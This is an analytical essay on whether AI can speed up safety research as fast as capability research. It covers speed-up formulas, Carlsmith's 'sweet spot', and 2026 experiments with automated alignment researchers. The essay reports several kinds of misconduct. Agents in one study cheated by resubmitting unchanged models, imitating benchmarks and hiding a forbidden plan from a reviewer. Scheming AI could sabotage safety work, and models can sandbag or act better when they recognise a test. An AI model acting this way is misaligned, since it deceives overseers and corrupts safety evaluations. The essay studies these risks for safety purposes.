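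## Automating safety research as fast as capability research

More capable AI can do some of the safety research. Researchers already use models to write code, run experiments and search transcripts for bad behaviour, and later systems may also come up with research ideas. But a system that can do safety research can probably do capability research too.

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, better AI speeds up capability research, which produces still better AI. In the safety loop, people widen the safety range by using AI that they know how to make safe. They can then safely use more capable AI, which helps them widen the range further. The capability loop could push the capability frontier beyond the safety range unless people widen the range fast enough or hold the frontier back.

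Besides doing alignment research, AI could find security holes before a rogue system does, forecast the risks of a planned model, or help rival countries agree on a slowdown and check that both comply. But slowing frontier AI development also deprives safety researchers of better AI, which partly stalls the automation of safety research.

A reader objected in the essay's comments that the frontier and the safety range aren't independent, and that each developer has its own frontier and safety range. A careful lab's safety loop does little to offset a careless lab's capability loop unless the careless lab adopts the safety results.

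### How the order changes the tax

Suppose a field needs one unit of safety work for every ten units of capability work, and a unit of either costs $1. The required tax is then 10 percent of capability spending. If AI makes capability research ten times as productive and safety research twice as productive, $10 buys 100 units of capability work, which require 10 units of safety work costing $5. The tax rises to 50 percent, even though a unit of safety work costs half as much as before. If AI instead made safety research ten times as productive and capability research twice as productive, the tax would fall to 2 percent.

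Cotton-Barratt argues that the required tax rises if AI automates capability research before safety research, and falls if the order is reversed. This is one reason he expects the tax to peak at moderate superintelligence.

### How human work limits the speed-up

If people still have to do half of the safety work, safety research can't go more than twice as fast, because their half takes as long as ever even if AI finishes the rest instantly. If people have to do only a tenth of the capability work, capability research can go up to ten times as fast. In general, if people do a share h of the work and AI does the rest k times as fast as people did, the whole speeds up by a factor of

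1/(h + (1 − h)/k).

| Speed of AI on its part | Speed-up of safety research (people do half) | Speed-up of capability research (people do a tenth) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 9.2 |
| Instant | 2 | 10 |

The gap between capability and safety research widens as AI gets faster. In the last row, a year yields ten years' worth of capability research but only two years' worth of safety research. If the two were in balance before, a lab would have to run capability research at a fifth of its possible speed to maintain that balance.

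Faster AI hardly helps safety researchers when humans still do half the work. Doubling the AI's speed from 10 to 20 times human speed raises the overall speed-up only from 1.8 to 1.9 times. Cutting the human share to a quarter, with the AI still at 10 times human speed, raises it to 3.1 times, but this means trusting AI with more of the judgement.

These limits assume that extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage of work on another. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, relaxes that assumption. He lets α be the share of research tasks that AI can do, and σ the ease with which researchers can substitute one task for another. With a fixed number of people and unlimited AI labour, research output can rise by at most a factor of

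(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)).

When σ is 0, this gives the same limits of 2 for safety research and 10 for capability research. At Tadepalli's baseline σ of 0.61, the limits are about 6 and 370. Safety research can then speed up more, but it can also fall much further behind capability research. These are upper limits, not forecasts. The model leaves out the compute that experiments need, which could keep capability research far below its limit.

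*Should we pace AI self improvement* cites a simple forecast by METR in which AI will do over 99 percent of AI research and development tasks by 2032. If tasks can't substitute for one another, that would put the ceiling on the speedup at 100 times or more. According to the same post, shortages of compute or data, or diminishing returns to research, may keep progress at its current rate. The forecast treats AI research as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the remaining work would be safety research.

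### Why AI may speed up capability research first

Capability researchers can often score their results automatically. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) points out that code and mathematics have answers a computer can check, so developers can train an automated researcher directly on them. Honesty and a lack of interest in power are much harder to define and score. Alignment research also raises questions that capability research doesn't, such as what a system should do when the people it answers to give conflicting instructions.

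*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that safety research is hard to automate as fast as capability research partly because alignment researchers must show what nobody can make a system do, while capability researchers show what it can do. One success proves that a model can solve a certain problem, but a thousand tests without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent (at 95 percent confidence). That is up to about 3,000 failures in a million uses, and an attacker will look for those cases. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) likewise suggests that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure. Companies also stand to make more money from better products than from most safety results.

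One rough forecast ranked ten fields of AI research by how soon AI might make each ten times as fast as it is today. The forecaster rated every field from 1 to 10 on seven factors, including how clear its feedback is and how much it depends on scarce compute, and took a weighted average. A higher score means an earlier predicted speed-up.

| Safety research | Score | Capability research | Score |
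|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 5.9 | Software that lets models act as agents | 7.4 |
| Control of possibly misaligned models | 5.8 | Efficiency of training and running models | 7.1 |
| Interpretability | 5.5 | Making and selecting training data | 6.2 |
| Supervision of AI with AI's help | 4.8 | Methods for later stages of training | 6.2 |
| Alignment theory | 4.0 | Algorithms for initial training | 5.4 |

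Four of the five capability fields score higher than every safety field. The exception is work on algorithms for initial training, where experiments use so much compute that extra labour helps less.

The forecaster spent about a week on the forecast, considered the model highly uncertain and asked readers to take the conclusions lightly. The ratings combine personal judgement with chatbots' opinions. Nearly all of the gap between the two averages comes from the clarity of feedback, because the other six factors roughly cancel out. Slightly more than doubling the weight on dependence on compute would remove the gap. So the forecast is mostly a judgement that clear feedback matters at least as much as compute, which is plausible but unproven.

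If the main obstacle is a lack of clear feedback, researchers could help by turning more safety problems into tasks with measurable results. Automation has begun with such tasks. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers only failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure. But a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Lermen cites Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, which mentioned being tested in about 1 percent of transcripts, while probes of its internal workings detected such awareness in 29 percent. An automated researcher that improves a test score may therefore have improved the model's behaviour only in tests.

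The gap may be smaller if alignment problems also slow capability research. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that they may, because developers can't make good use of systems they can't control. For example, OpenAI suspended many research runs in August 2026. A lab that wants to automate its research therefore has a commercial reason to fund some safety work, but only as much as it needs to keep its current AI useful, which may be much less than its next system requires.

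Cotton-Barratt suspects that an AI with a deep enough understanding of a field could rely on its own judgement instead of simple metrics. If so, the advantage that capability research gets from having such metrics will fade as AI approaches strong superintelligence. Until then, labs have to use AI that needs simple metrics.

### The sweet spot

Carlsmith thinks safety research could gain most in a "sweet spot", a range of capability in which AI can greatly improve safety work but can't overpower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. Better security and monitoring would widen this range, because a more capable system still couldn't take over.

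If developers can hold back only for a limited time, Carlsmith sees a case for doing so in the sweet spot. If AI makes safety research 1.2 times as fast before the sweet spot and four times as fast inside it, a one-year pause yields the equivalent of 1.2 years of unaided research before it and four years inside it. A pause after the sweet spot might yield still more, but developers would spend it working with systems that could overpower them. In Gan's takeoff model, though, more productive research justified a much later pause only if much of the knowledge gained early also went out of date.

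Carlsmith doesn't regard his argument as conclusive. Slowing down early may not reduce how much governments and labs can slow down later, since they gain practice and build institutions that make it easier to do again. He also accepts that people have good reason to distrust a plan to race until disaster is close and only then slow down. The sweet spot is more dangerous than earlier stages, because its systems are closer to being able to take over and can drive rapid capability progress.

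The period when AI can transform safety research but cannot yet overpower people may be very short. If AI makes capability research ten times as fast, progress that would have taken a year takes about five weeks. There may even be no such period. Developers would then have to rely on the AI choosing not to overpower people, which requires them to have made real progress on alignment already.

### Judging the results

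In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sets the goal of building AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, which is more modest than building aligned superintelligence. People could keep checking the AI's work, so building it wouldn't mean handing over control.

Perhaps the most basic objection is that people can't tell good alignment research from bad. Experts still disagree about which existing work is good, and an AI that learns to please them may produce research that merely looks convincing. Carlsmith replies that much alignment research is ordinary experimental science. If an AI claims that a certain kind of training makes models deceptive, other researchers can run the training and check. They can test such claims faster than biologists can test theirs, because they have complete access to the model and don't have to wait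 for cells or organisms to grow.

He is more worried about conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. The overall case that a new system is safe is partly conceptual. He proposes automating experimental work first and using it to find better ways to evaluate conceptual research. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can reach those results by working with the model.

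This is a sensible way to find out which methods of supervision work. But the physicists' test requires somebody to know the right answer already, and perhaps nobody does for a new question about alignment. Researchers would have to assume that a method that works on old questions also works on new ones. A mistake would also do more harm than in capability research, because a lab can rerun a failed capability experiment but may not get a second attempt after a mistaken safety case.

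Another problem is the amount of work people would have to judge. Lermen estimates that 10,000 AI researchers would write about a trillion tokens a day, some 10,000 times as much as 1,000 people could read working full-time. If people insisted on reading everything, safety research would slow to their reading speed. They could rely on summaries by other AIs, but they would need to trust those AIs, and the research is supposed to work out how to build trustworthy AI.

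### Sabotage and lack of time

A scheming AI, one that hides its own aims, might do capability work well but safety work badly, slipping errors into its results or holding back good ideas. People who check research for honest mistakes could miss faults that an AI has deliberately hidden.

Carlsmith thought in 2025 that the models of the time were very unlikely to be scheming. If AI learns to do expert-level research soon, he argues, the systems doing it may resemble those models. If the new systems do scheme, developers might still detect it and train it away. As a last resort, developers could use research from a system they distrust, provided they can check the results thoroughly and block its other ways of doing harm. Carlsmith finds this option frightening and would want it to be temporary. It suits experiments much better than conceptual work, which is hardest to check.

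OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra have since shown that a model can underperform without being detected when told to, but they have not shown that it would choose to do so without being told.

A trustworthy first system must also lead to trustworthy successors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a programme in which each generation of AI helps people make the next one safe, and people hand over more of the work each time. The programme depends on the first generation not scheming. The hope is that each step in capability is small enough for the current generation to handle, but smaller steps mean more of them. If each step has a 95 percent chance of going well and a failure is irreversible, the chance that ten steps all go well is only about 60 percent.

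Carlsmith has less of an answer to the objection that there will be too little time or money. Alignment is a young field with few experts and little material to train on, so labs would have to put a lot of tedious work into making AI good at it. They would also have to give that AI enough compute and slow capability research while it works. Labs would therefore still need some restraint, though less than they would without automation.

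### Whether people must make the breakthrough first

Some critics reject using AI to automate alignment research. Carlsmith cites Leahy and colleagues (2024), who argue that people need aligned AI before they can safely use AI to work on alignment. He also reports that MIRI's leaders, as of early 2024, wanted humanity to enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted.

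Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, welcomes some help from AI but says that fully automating alignment research "seems a contradiction in terms". Building the automated researcher would be the last alignment work people did, so its safety would depend on what they understood by then.

Carlsmith argues that building an AI that can only do alignment research at the level of a human expert is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and probably much easier, because the superintelligence could certainly do that research too. If people can solve the full problem, they can also build the automated researcher, which would then work faster than they do. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show how much easier the smaller task is. If nearly all the difficulty lies in making any highly capable AI trustworthy, people gain little by starting with the weaker system.

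Under the critics' alternative, alignment research goes at human speed and capability research must wait for it. Enhancing human intelligence could take a long time, and Carlsmith doubts that governments would keep up a global pause for that long. He therefore wants much stronger evidence against automated alignment research, including from a serious attempt to make it work, before anyone gives up on it.

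## What automated safety research has achieved so far

Anthropic published several attempts to automate alignment research in 2026. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published in August by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, covered the widest range of targets, using AI agents to train ten known faults out of language models.

### Ten failures that researchers can already measure

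The ten failures include deception, power seeking, jailbreaks, sycophancy (giving up a correct answer because the user believes something else) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how people measure success). For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose a small open model, with about 2 to 7 billion parameters, and three to five public benchmarks. Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents then worked on the failure in parallel for up to 48 hours.

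Each agent read a survey of earlier research, looked at what the other agents had tried, picked a method and wrote it up before seeing any result. Another copy of Claude checked the code. The agent then trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU, and a separate program scored it. The rules barred agents from training on benchmark questions or on answers from a stronger model, so any improvement had to come from the method.

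The score is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closes:

(score − baseline)/(1 − baseline).

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9 on a benchmark closes 75 percent of the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined these percentages across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score than an ordinary average when results are uneven. Closing 80 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 20 percent on another gives 40 percent instead of 50, and a model that doesn't improve on one of the benchmarks scores zero overall.

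Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held in Petri, an auditing tool that uses simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already described an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak, but the August study covered many more failures.

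### The comparison with human researchers

For seven of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each researcher had up to eight hours. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison between researchers and agents, because the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing how they scored, while the agents could revise theirs many times. This difference matters more because an idea that fixes three benchmarks but leaves a fourth unchanged scores zero. An agent can repair such an idea in the next round, but the researchers couldn't. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without harming the model's general capabilities.

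The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scores, so part of it is luck. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high. On deception, Anthropic's summary compares 85 percent of the gap for the agents with 20 percent for humans, but the human figure is an average over six researchers. The agents' best method was only 20 percent better than the best human proposal.

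The difference in cost is harder to dispute. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, while Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours therefore cost about $960, plus the GPUs, while one researcher working for eight hours costs $1,200. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results, but people had already decided which failures to study and how to measure them, and the $960 doesn't include that work.

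*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a later version of the paper, reports that a monitor found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a higher score by chance. Others built training data that imitated a benchmark, or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these attempts was included in the reported results. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

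### From small models to production

An earlier experiment shows why tests on small models need caution. People who supervise an AI much smarter than themselves will be like a weak teacher with a strong student. Researchers imitate this by having a weak model supervise the training of a stronger one. There is a gap between the teacher's score and the score the student could reach with perfect supervision, and researchers measure how much of it the student recovers. If the teacher scores 60 and the student could reach 80, a student that scores 70 has recovered half the gap.

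Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that human researchers recovered 23 percent of the gap and AI agents recovered 97 percent. In the example, the student would score 64.6 with the humans' method and 79.4 with the agents'. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 did the work in about 800 combined hours, for about $18,000. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues concluded that automating this kind of research is already practical.

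But the experiment used small Qwen models, and The Decoder reports that the gain vanished in production. The method the agents found worked extremely well in one setting but didn't lower the alignment tax on the models Anthropic sells. The August study checked for this more carefully by testing its methods on unseen benchmarks and larger models.

It also included a first test on a model close to the frontier. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The early version had received some initial alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic adds before release. Sonnet could write training data but couldn't invent new training methods. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best one closed 65 percent of the gap across the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8.

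The winning solution used about 2,400 training examples. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure, but that overstates the gain, because the normal procedure has to deal with many failures besides these ten, and Sonnet chose its solution by checking scores on the same kind of audit that produced the 65 percent. Still, a weaker model achieved most of a commercial lab's result on these failures in two and a half days.

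### Research questions without a score

All these agents had a numerical score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without one in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had worked on those papers to grade the results. One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model's input data differ from its training data.

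Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further GPU credit and full web access. The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help, although most of the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments.

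The agents failed mostly through poor judgement. They proposed sensible hypotheses, similar to the researchers' own, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds, but this doesn't prove it can recognise good work, since a reviewer that rejected everything would have done the same.

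Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same problems, so the result doesn't depend on one model. They also released the expert reviews so others can check the grading.

The result matches a forecast by one of the graders. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) divided alignment research by how easy it is to specify and check. In March, Africa expected AI to take over almost all well-specified technical work within 6 to 12 months. He expected much less progress in turning vague worries into precise questions, where AI might make researchers about twice as productive. He thought AI was unlikely to replace, within 18 months, human judgement about which questions matter. His example of slow progress was Google DeepMind's work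 on debate, which had run into unexpected problems despite a strong team and access to automation.

Africa may have been biased toward confirming his own forecast, but the other grader gave an even lower score. If the forecast is right, automation reduces the effort of carrying out safety research much faster than the effort of deciding what to do. By the earlier speed-up formula, the human share of the work then limits the gain, however little effort the experiments take.

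### How much of the research AI does

Labs have begun to measure AI's role in their own research. Anthropic's index uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the two levels most relevant here. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" the work at this level.

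Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and separate copies of Claude assigned the levels, which independent graders might have assigned differently.

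The index measures how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the work goes. If the 26 percent took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. AI help with the remaining tasks would increase this speedup, but slow human steps would limit it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic by June.

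Outsiders have found the speed-up hard to judge. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, partly because the sample was small and people are poor at estimating such effects. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so readers can't check the reasoning.

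OpenAI has released less systematic evidence. Kirgis and colleagues note that the company advertised in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. The 81-page system card doesn't mention this contribution.

The 26 percent covers safety and capability research together, so a rise in the index could mean that AI is speeding up either or both. Anthropic's compute figures separate the two. Safety received 6 percent of research compute in one week of July, and The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* reports a safety share of 12 percent for research that AI carried out itself. Both figures are conservative, because Anthropic counted work as capability research when it advanced safety and capability equally.

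If the total includes the research done by AI, these figures imply that AI-run research used about twice as large a share of safety compute as of capability compute. One would expect the opposite if automation favoured capability research. But the figures compare only inputs, in a single week. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj reports Anthropic's warning that safety research can take a lot of time without much compute. People may also still run the largest capability experiments, which would lower AI's share of capability compute even if AI had greatly sped up the rest. A lab would have to publish how much faster each kind of research now goes for the two to be compared properly.

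### Failures without a test

All ten failures in the August study had benchmarks before the agents started. Nobody can score a method on an undefined failure, so the best available evidence about undefined failures comes from tests that were new to the agents. The unseen benchmarks and the Petri audits tested for the same failures in different forms. Most of the gains carried over, but only because the agents had several benchmarks to work with. When agents improved their score on just one, the result didn't generalise.

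In another trial, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge rated as novel. These methods did at least as well on the benchmarks as the ordinary ones. In the Petri audits, however, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Two methods with similar scores can therefore lead to different behaviour in situations that the benchmarks don't cover.

A fix for one failure can also make another one worse. When Sonnet worked on the early version of Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues rejected any solution that significantly worsened one of the ten failures, but they couldn't do this for failures they had no test for. They suggest training a model to forecast which new failures the next generation will show, using earlier generations for practice. That might give developers a warning, but entirely new kinds of failure would be the hardest to forecast.

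*Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that even honest agents could make systematic errors that neither they nor people notice. The August study largely avoids this danger by sticking to failures with fixed tests, so it offers little evidence about how to handle the danger.

### Which costs fell, and for how long

Automated research has most clearly reduced the one-off cost of finding a method. For a failure with good benchmarks, a few agents can now try about 150 methods in two days for roughly the price of one researcher's working day, plus GPU time. Applying the chosen method to a small model takes about half an hour on one GPU. Because the method changes only the model's weights, it doesn't make the model more expensive to run, unlike a classifier, which uses compute in every conversation.

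The loss of capability is less certain. Chen and colleagues tested only mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following. They rejected a method only if the trained model's 95 percent confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's. On a test with 500 questions and an original score of 70 percent, a drop of almost eight points could pass. The real losses may be much smaller, but this check can't show that the tax on capability is close to zero. Chen and colleagues first wrote that the methods preserved general capability, and added "largely" in a later version.

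The evidence for these savings is firm for ten failures in small models, and more tentative for the same failures in one early version of Opus 4.8. Nobody has tested whether the improvements survive the extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks that frontier models go through. If they don't, a lab could repeat the search for each new model, which would take only 60 hours each time. People would also have to keep building harder benchmarks, since the old ones become too easy for more capable models.

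The saving would be much smaller for failures that appear only when an agent works for days. If each test took two days, five agents could try only five methods in the time they now take to try about 150. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. The fixed-capability tax could keep falling for familiar failures, but the frontier tax could come to depend on the failures that automated researchers are slowest to study.
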